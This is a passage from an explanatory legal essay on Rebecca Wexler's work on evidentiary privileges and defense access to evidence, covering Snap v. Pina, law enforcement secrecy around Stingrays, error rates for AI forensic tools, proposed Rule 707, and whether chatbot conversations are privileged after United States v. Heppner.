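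Wexler's answer is weaker on civil lawsuits. If the Act creates no privilege against a murder defendant, it is hard to see why it would create one against a business suing a competitor. Didwania is right that if courts accepted Wexler's theory, litigants could obtain private messages in ordinary lawsuits, where lawyers often issue subpoenas without asking a judge. Congress could avoid this by writing an exception for criminal defendants only, and Didwania argues that any change should come from Congress.

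He adds that defendants can usually get messages in other ways, from the user, the recipient, or the government. But in John Doe's case, asking his accuser for her SpoofCard records would almost certainly have failed, because she had faked the evidence, and the prosecutor saw no reason to request them.

### The Snap case in California

Courts still have not adopted Wexler's theory, but in 2024 a California appeals court ruled for a defendant on a different one. Adrian Pina, charged with murdering his brother Samuel, wanted Samuel's social media posts and messages from the two years before his death. According to Justia's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, Pina's lawyer believed the material might show Samuel's violent character. Samuel could no longer consent to its release, Snap refused to provide it, and Meta ignored the subpoena. The companies also pointed out that the government might be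 able to get the messages with a warrant, Lawfare reported.

The California Court of Appeal held that the Act did not protect the companies because they access and use their customers' information for their own business purposes. It allowed disclosure after a judge's private review of the material.

This theory would probably weaken privacy more than Wexler's would. Under hers, the Act would still forbid a company to give messages to an advertiser or a curious stranger, and only a valid subpoena would override that ban. If the Act doesn't cover Snap and Meta, it doesn't stop them from disclosing messages, with or without a subpoena. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, where Wexler interned as a student, asked the California Supreme Court to reverse the decision, arguing that people reasonably expect their communications to stay private even though a company can access them.

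The California Supreme Court agreed in September 2024 to review the case. A brief on NACDL's *Snap v. Pina* page offered a simpler way to decide it, using Wexler's argument that the Stored Communications Act does not "impliedly create an unqualified evidentiary privilege." Snap and Meta answered in April 2025 that the Act's text is unambiguous, according to MLex's *Snap, Meta say defense lawyers, professors misinterpret Stored Communications Act* (2025). As of July 2026, *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, a case summary by the California appellate law firm GMSR, listed no decision. A ruling for Pina on the privilege argument would be the first major court victory for the position in "Privacy as Privilege."

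### Evidence stored abroad

Wexler has extended the argument to data that foreign privacy laws protect. In the CLOUD Act of 2018, Congress gave law enforcement special procedures for getting around those laws but created nothing similar for the defense. Most treaties for gathering evidence abroad are also reserved for law enforcement.

In *Life, Liberty, and Data Privacy* (2023), Wexler makes a constitutional argument against this. Courts have tended to treat prosecutors' special tools as executive powers, which defendants have no right to share. She argues that some of these tools are better understood as judicial powers, to which defendants have a stronger claim. The argument is promising for CLOUD Act procedures because they include orders that judges issue.

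### When the police keep their methods secret

The second barrier is law enforcement privilege, a judge-made rule that lets police and prosecutors withhold details of investigative methods. A court first decides whether the privilege applies and then weighs the need for secrecy against the defendant's need for the information. In *Law Enforcement Privilege* (2025), Wexler found that more than 1,100 federal opinions had cited the privilege over the previous forty years.

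The privilege can keep defendants from challenging both the legality of a search and the accuracy of the evidence. In *United States v. Pirosko* (2015), a federal appeals court relied on the privilege to deny the defense a chance to test internet monitoring software. In another case that Wexler describes, a judge refused a similar request even though the program's output was the only evidence for several charges.

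Wexler proposes abolishing the trade secret privilege in criminal cases, but not this privilege. She accepts that some methods would stop working if everyone knew about them. But she objects that courts have turned this reason for having the privilege into the test for granting it. They ask whether suspects could evade a method if it became public, and for most secret methods the police can plausibly say yes. The defense is asking for a lawyer and perhaps an expert to see the information under court supervision, not for the method to be made public.

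She would have judges ask how much that disclosure would add to the existing risk of a leak:

added risk = chance of a leak if the defense sees the information − chance of a leak if it does not

Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely, so Wexler looks to how carefully the police have guarded the information. The judge would first ask who already had access and on what conditions, which the police can answer in open court without describing the method itself. If they shared the information freely, their claim that a courtroom disclosure would be dangerous is hard to believe. If they guarded it well, the judge would ask whether a protective order could protect it at least as well. If it could, the judge should normally order disclosure.

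### The Stingray test

The Stingray, the imitation phone tower that Wexler encountered at the Legal Aid Society, is her main example of abuse. Police used the devices for more than a decade, often without a warrant, while concealing them from courts. Some officers lied about the technology or refused to answer questions about it on the witness stand. Sales contracts required police departments to withhold details even "in response to court ordered disclosure," and prosecutors sometimes dropped cases to avoid revealing them. The secrecy ended largely because a defendant representing himself spent years in prison researching how the police had found him. Several courts then held that the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, requires police to get a warrant to use a Stingray.

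A judge applying her test in, say, 2010 would have had to compare the police's precautions with a protective order before ruling, since the contracts show that the police had taken secrecy seriously. Police departments across the country had the devices, and their officers were bound mainly by contract and workplace rules. A defense lawyer and one expert, facing punishment for contempt if they talked, would probably have added little risk, so the judge should have ordered disclosure. The defense could have challenged a warrantless search without the engineering details, because the most important fact was that the police had used a Stingray at all.

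Police can reasonably reply that although a single disclosure may add little risk, they may use the same tool in thousands of cases. Each case brings in another lawyer, expert and defendant, and the defendant may have friends who want to know how the tool works. A leak cannot be undone, and it would damage investigations unrelated to the case in which it happened. Past precautions are also an imperfect guide to whether a method deserves secrecy, because a careless department might still have a method worth protecting.

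Wexler's test can accommodate some of this. A judge can forbid the lawyer to share the information with the client, and can use one expert or a secure inspection site for several cases. Disclosure is only the default, so the police can argue that a particular method is unusually easy to leak. That argument is strongest when a single detail, such as the name of a file that investigators use as bait, would let suspects avoid detection. It is much weaker for a long computer program that an expert must examine for weeks.

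### Proof without disclosure

Zero-knowledge proofs could sometimes make the choice less stark. "Verification Dilemmas, Law, and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs," a 2022 article by Wexler and her co-authors, considers situations in which people must reveal a secret to prove something about it. A police laboratory could publish a cryptographic commitment to its software, which fixes the program's contents without showing them, like a sealed envelope. The laboratory could later prove mathematically that the result in a defendant's case came from running exactly that program on specific data. This would have been useful with New York's FST, whose makers changed the program after a state commission had approved it. But the proof would confirm only the statement that someone chose to test. If the approved program contained a scientific mistake, or an officer entered the wrong data, the proof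 would still succeed, and the defense would still need a way to find the error.

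## Judging AI evidence and protecting conversations with chatbots

In *Metrics Not Thresholds* (2026), Wexler draws on evidence law to argue that, for AI tools in the criminal legal system, regulators should require or encourage measures of reliability that people who rely on the tools can understand. She opposes setting a minimum score and banning every tool that falls below it.

### Error rates instead of a pass mark

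In a hypothetical example of the difference, a laboratory tests two face recognition programs on 1,000 pairs of photos of the same person and 1,000 pairs of different people.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Same-person pairs correctly matched | 900 | 990 |
| Different-person pairs wrongly matched | 10 | 50 |
| Overall accuracy | 94.5% | 97% |

A regulator with a 95% minimum would ban A and allow B, even though A's matches are stronger evidence. B wrongly matches strangers five times as often as A, and that mistake can convict an innocent person. A match from A is 90 times as likely if the photos show the same person as if they show strangers (90% ÷ 1%), while a match from B is only about 20 times as likely (99% ÷ 5%).

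If the regulator instead required developers to report error rates, both programs could stay in use. A detective looking for leads might choose B because it misses fewer true matches. A jury should give more weight to a match from A.

Evidence law offers a model for this approach. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and a reliable method that the expert has applied reliably, but it sets no minimum accuracy. The judge decides whether the testimony is reliable enough for the case. If the jury hears it, the other side can question the expert about errors, and the jurors decide how much weight to give the testimony.

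But judges and jurors may misread the figures. Suppose police use program A, which has a false match rate of 1%, to search for a culprit among 10,000 people. The search will produce about 100 wrong matches and at most one right one. Without other evidence, the chance that any particular match is right is therefore below 1%, but a juror who hears "1% error rate" might conclude that it is 99%.

*Up to the Courts*, an article on forensic testimony in the journal *Judicature*, describes the argument that jurors generally lack the experience to spot a method's limitations. It adds that jurors who have no concrete information about error tend to give experts too much weight. The second point supports Wexler, since jurors may do worse with no figures than with confusing ones. But developers would have to report figures that suit the way the method is used, such as how many false matches to expect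 in a search of a given size.

Her proposal is less convincing for decisions that nobody reviews. An officer who makes an arrest because of a match has no opposing lawyer to explain the false match rate, and a defendant who pleads guilty may never learn that rate. For a tool that performs barely better than chance, a ban would be simpler and safer than a warning.

### AI that a court can inspect

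An error rate describes how often a tool is wrong in general, but a defendant also needs to know whether it is wrong in their case. Garrett, Carriquiry and colleagues (2024) put more weight on this second question in *AI and Criminal Procedure Rights*, which was submitted to the US Justice Department's research agency and published by Duke's Wilson Center for Science and Justice. When the government uses AI to produce evidence against a defendant, they want a "strong presumption" in favor of fully interpretable systems, which let people see which factors led to a prediction. Anyone who wanted to use a "black box" in court would have to meet a high burden of justification. Garrett and Rudin (2024) argue for a similar presumption in *The Right to a Glass Box*.

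Their best example is a typing error in the data behind a prisoner's risk score. Studies of average accuracy would not reveal the error, but a lawyer who could see which facts produced the score could check them and work out the correct score.

Garrett and colleagues argue that interpretable models have been as accurate as black boxes in studies of reoffending and image recognition, although people often defend black boxes as more accurate. Their evidence is probably strongest for risk scores, which can use a short list of facts about a person. If the most accurate tool for some other task were a black box, a court would have to choose between that tool and a less accurate one whose mistakes are easier to find.

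The two proposals overlap, since Garrett and his co-authors also want independent testing and disclosure of errors, and Wexler has long wanted defense experts to inspect software. However, the presumption would usually keep an accurate but opaque tool out of court, while Wexler's approach would let people use it as long as they knew its error rates.

### Judicial bias and cloned voices

Clear figures will not help much if a judge treats them differently depending on who presents them. Wexler's "Party-Blind Review," listed in Columbia Law School's *Most Recent Additions* (2026), proposes a way to reduce judicial bias in rulings on whether to admit expert evidence. As the title indicates, the judge would review the evidence without knowing which side had offered it. A judge who trusted police laboratories more than defense experts, for instance, would be less able to act on that preference.

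This would be hard to arrange in many criminal cases, because a report linking the defendant to a gun almost certainly comes from the prosecution. It might work better for general questions, such as whether scientists have tested a method on samples like the one in the case. Lawyers could ask a judge to decide those questions without revealing the result.

Other AI evidence is passed off in court as an ordinary recording. In March 2025 Wexler published "AI-Generated Voice Evidence Poses Dangers in Court" in *Lawfare* with Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, an expert on digital forgeries. Under the federal rules, a witness who knows someone's voice can identify it on a recording. John Doe's accuser fooled the police with only a voice changer and a whisper, and a good voice clone could fool a witness who knows the voice. Cross-examination might not help, because the witness would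 be sincere.

### Proposed Rule 707

The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules has been studying AI since 2023. Wexler spoke at its workshop on April 19, 2024, more than a year before it published a draft of Rule 707.

The draft was meant to close a gap: an expert who relies on an AI tool must satisfy Rule 702, but an ordinary witness might be able to repeat the tool's answer without showing that it is reliable. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives an example from Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt: no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

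The August 2025 version was two sentences long, according to the *Texas Law Review* essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. It applied the requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, except for the output of simple scientific instruments. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026).

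In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), described the response as mixed. Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. Most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

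Andrea Roth, an evidence scholar at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* called her recommendations especially influential. Critics feared the rule would make it easier to introduce AI evidence without an expert. Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this."

In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule but decided not to recommend it yet. The new draft refers to "artificial intelligence" and requires the party offering the evidence to notify the other side. That party must also provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its answer, though a judge may accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

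No version is in force. The new text needs another round of public comment, so it cannot take effect before December 2029, according to the *Texas Law Review* essay. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether such a rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bellin would instead use the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes statements made outside court. The committee doubted that hearsay law would apply, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

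Like "Metrics Not Thresholds," Rule 707 sets no minimum accuracy. But it would do little for defendants like Martell Chubbs. Prosecutors can present TrueAllele's results through an expert, in which case Rule 702 already applies, and neither rule entitles the defense to see the source code.

### United States v. Heppner

Prosecutors may also want to read what defendants type into AI chatbots. Bradley Heppner, a company executive, faced charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Once he knew he was the target of an investigation, he used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to prepare reports on what he might argue in his defense. His lawyers had not asked him to, but he later shared the contents with them. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home.

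Judge Jed Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, ruled that prosecutors could read them. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and the judge found problems with every part of that definition:

- **Claude is not a lawyer.** For Rakoff, this was enough to defeat the claim. He added that every recognized privilege requires a trusting human relationship.
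- **The exchanges were not confidential.** Anthropic's privacy policy told users that the company collected what they typed, trained Claude on it and might disclose it to others, including government regulators.
- **Heppner was not seeking legal advice in the required sense.** Rakoff called this a closer question, since Heppner's lawyers said that he had used Claude in order to talk to them. But he did so on his own initiative, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice. If his lawyers had told him to use it, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent.

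Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material that people prepare for litigation. Rakoff held that it did not apply because the documents did not reveal the lawyers' strategy and the lawyers had neither written nor requested them.

### Roth and Wexler's answer

That September, Roth and Wexler (2026) replied in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*. They argue that existing law, properly applied, already protects some conversations with chatbots. They do not ask for a new "AI privilege," which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested.

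They begin with the help clients get from nonlawyers. A client who speaks only Farsi may need an interpreter, and one with complicated finances may need an accountant. The leading case, *United States v. Kovel* (1961), lets the privilege cover a helper who is "necessary, or at least highly useful" to the client's consultation with the lawyer.

The *Kovel* court saw no significant difference between an interpreter whom the lawyer provides and one whom the client brings along, so Roth and Wexler conclude that Heppner's lawyers did not have to direct him to use Claude. In their view, a client should have the chance to show that a chatbot was necessary, perhaps to organize information for the lawyer or to put an idea into words the lawyer would understand. The client would have the burden of proof.

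On confidentiality, they argue that the law requires reasonable precautions, not perfect secrecy. A client who confides in an impostor keeps the privilege if the client reasonably believed the person was a lawyer. Nobody expects clients to study an online service's technical fine print. Even if a company trains its chatbot on clients' prompts, incriminating details about a named person are unlikely to reach other users.

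Their work-product argument relies on the text of the federal rules. The civil rule protects material prepared "by or for" a party, and the criminal rule covers documents "made by the defendant." In 2026, two federal courts ruled that exchanges with chatbots by people representing themselves in civil cases were work product, although one of the courts may not have needed to decide the point.

### Why the shortage of lawyers matters

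San Francisco's public defenders recently risked jail for contempt rather than take on more cases. Their clients might reasonably believe that an overworked lawyer cannot do enough research. Roth and Wexler acknowledge that the classic cases are about lawyers who lacked a skill, such as speaking a foreign language. But they see no sharp line between lacking expertise and lacking time, because a lawyer with unlimited time could learn Farsi or accounting.

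Some people have no lawyer. The Constitution guarantees a free lawyer in a criminal case only if the defendant is actually sentenced to jail, and there is no general right to one in civil cases. The necessity test cannot help people who have no lawyer to consult, so they depend on the work-product doctrine. A defendant without a lawyer might use a chatbot to weigh a plea offer and plan cross-examinations, and prosecutors who read those exchanges would know the defense in advance. Roth and Wexler note that the government could not have obtained the same prompts in discovery if a lawyer had typed them.

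### Objections

The necessity test may protect fewer people than this suggests. One federal appeals court requires a helper to be "nearly indispensable." Another, whose rulings bind Rakoff, has held that a conversation is not protected just because it significantly helped the lawyer. A client relying on the shortage argument might also have to prove that their own lawyer was too busy to do the job properly. And because the test depends on the facts of each case, people cannot know as they type whether their words will stay private, which is a serious weakness in a privilege meant to encourage frankness.

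Their answer on confidentiality is also incomplete. It addresses training and fine print, but Rakoff also relied on Anthropic's stated right to disclose personal data in connection with litigation, even without a subpoena. He cited the law professor Ira Robbins, who opposes an AI privilege partly because a lawyer owes duties to the client and is subject to professional discipline. An interpreter is not a lawyer either, but a court can question and punish an interpreter, unlike a chatbot.

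Roth and Wexler write that Rakoff assumed the work-product doctrine covers only material that lawyers create. He actually accepted that it can cover material from other people, but insisted that its purpose is to protect lawyers' thinking. The criminal rule limits what a defendant must hand over in discovery, and Rakoff gave a good reason for setting it aside, which was that the FBI had seized Heppner's documents with a warrant. Roth and Wexler accept that the warrant was enough to seize the documents, though privilege can still limit what investigators read afterward. They concede that Heppner might have lost under their own necessity test.

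Protecting chatbot exchanges could also hide requests for help with a crime. A suspect in recent Florida shootings asked ChatGPT how to conceal the crime, and Roth and Wexler agree that prosecutors should be able to use such messages. They note that privilege does not cover exchanges that enable a crime or fraud. They also reject a broader theory from some of Rakoff's critics, who compare a chatbot to a private Google Doc. That theory would protect even prompts that did little to help a client get legal services.

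### Which privileges does Wexler support?

Wexler and Aziz Huq have also argued for keeping some information from the authorities. Where abortion is a crime, a patient's messages and search history can become evidence. In June 2022, shortly before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, Wexler and Huq wrote in *The Washington Post* about how technology companies could help women after the ruling. They published the article "Digital Privacy for Reproductive Choice in the Post-Roe Era" in 2023.

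They have since argued in a *Los Angeles Times* essay that courts can protect transgender health care by recognizing a patient-physician privilege. Federal courts have generally not recognized one, although the Supreme Court created a privilege for psychotherapy in 1996.

So Wexler does not oppose privileges as such. Her positions vary with the people they protect:

| Source of secrecy | Whom it mainly protects | Wexler's position |
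|---|---|---|
| Trade secret privilege | Software companies | Abolish it in criminal cases |
| Law enforcement privilege | Police and prosecutors | Keep it, but make it harder to claim |
| Stored Communications Act | Internet users and companies | Do not treat it as a privilege against defense subpoenas |
| Attorney-client privilege and work product | Clients and people representing themselves | Apply them to chatbots where existing tests allow |
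| Patient-physician privilege | Patients | Recognize it |

The Stored Communications Act complicates the pattern because it protects ordinary people's messages, yet Wexler would let a defendant subpoena them. She seems to care most about who wants the information. She resists secrecy that keeps evidence from criminal defendants, but is more sympathetic to secrecy that shields people from the government.

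She also wants judges to be open about creating or changing privileges. In "Privacy as Privilege," she objected that courts had created a privilege without calling it one. Roth and Wexler similarly say that courts may expand or narrow privileges for the age of AI but should do so explicitly. A judge could, for example, openly recognize a patient-physician privilege after weighing its benefits against the evidence it would hide.

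But a privilege that protects patients from the government could also keep evidence from a defendant. Suppose the main witness against a defendant had told her doctor a different story about how she was injured. A patient-physician privilege might hide that conversation from the defense, even though it could help prove the defendant innocent. A judge could make an exception for criminal trials, but then patients could no longer be sure their conversations would stay private.
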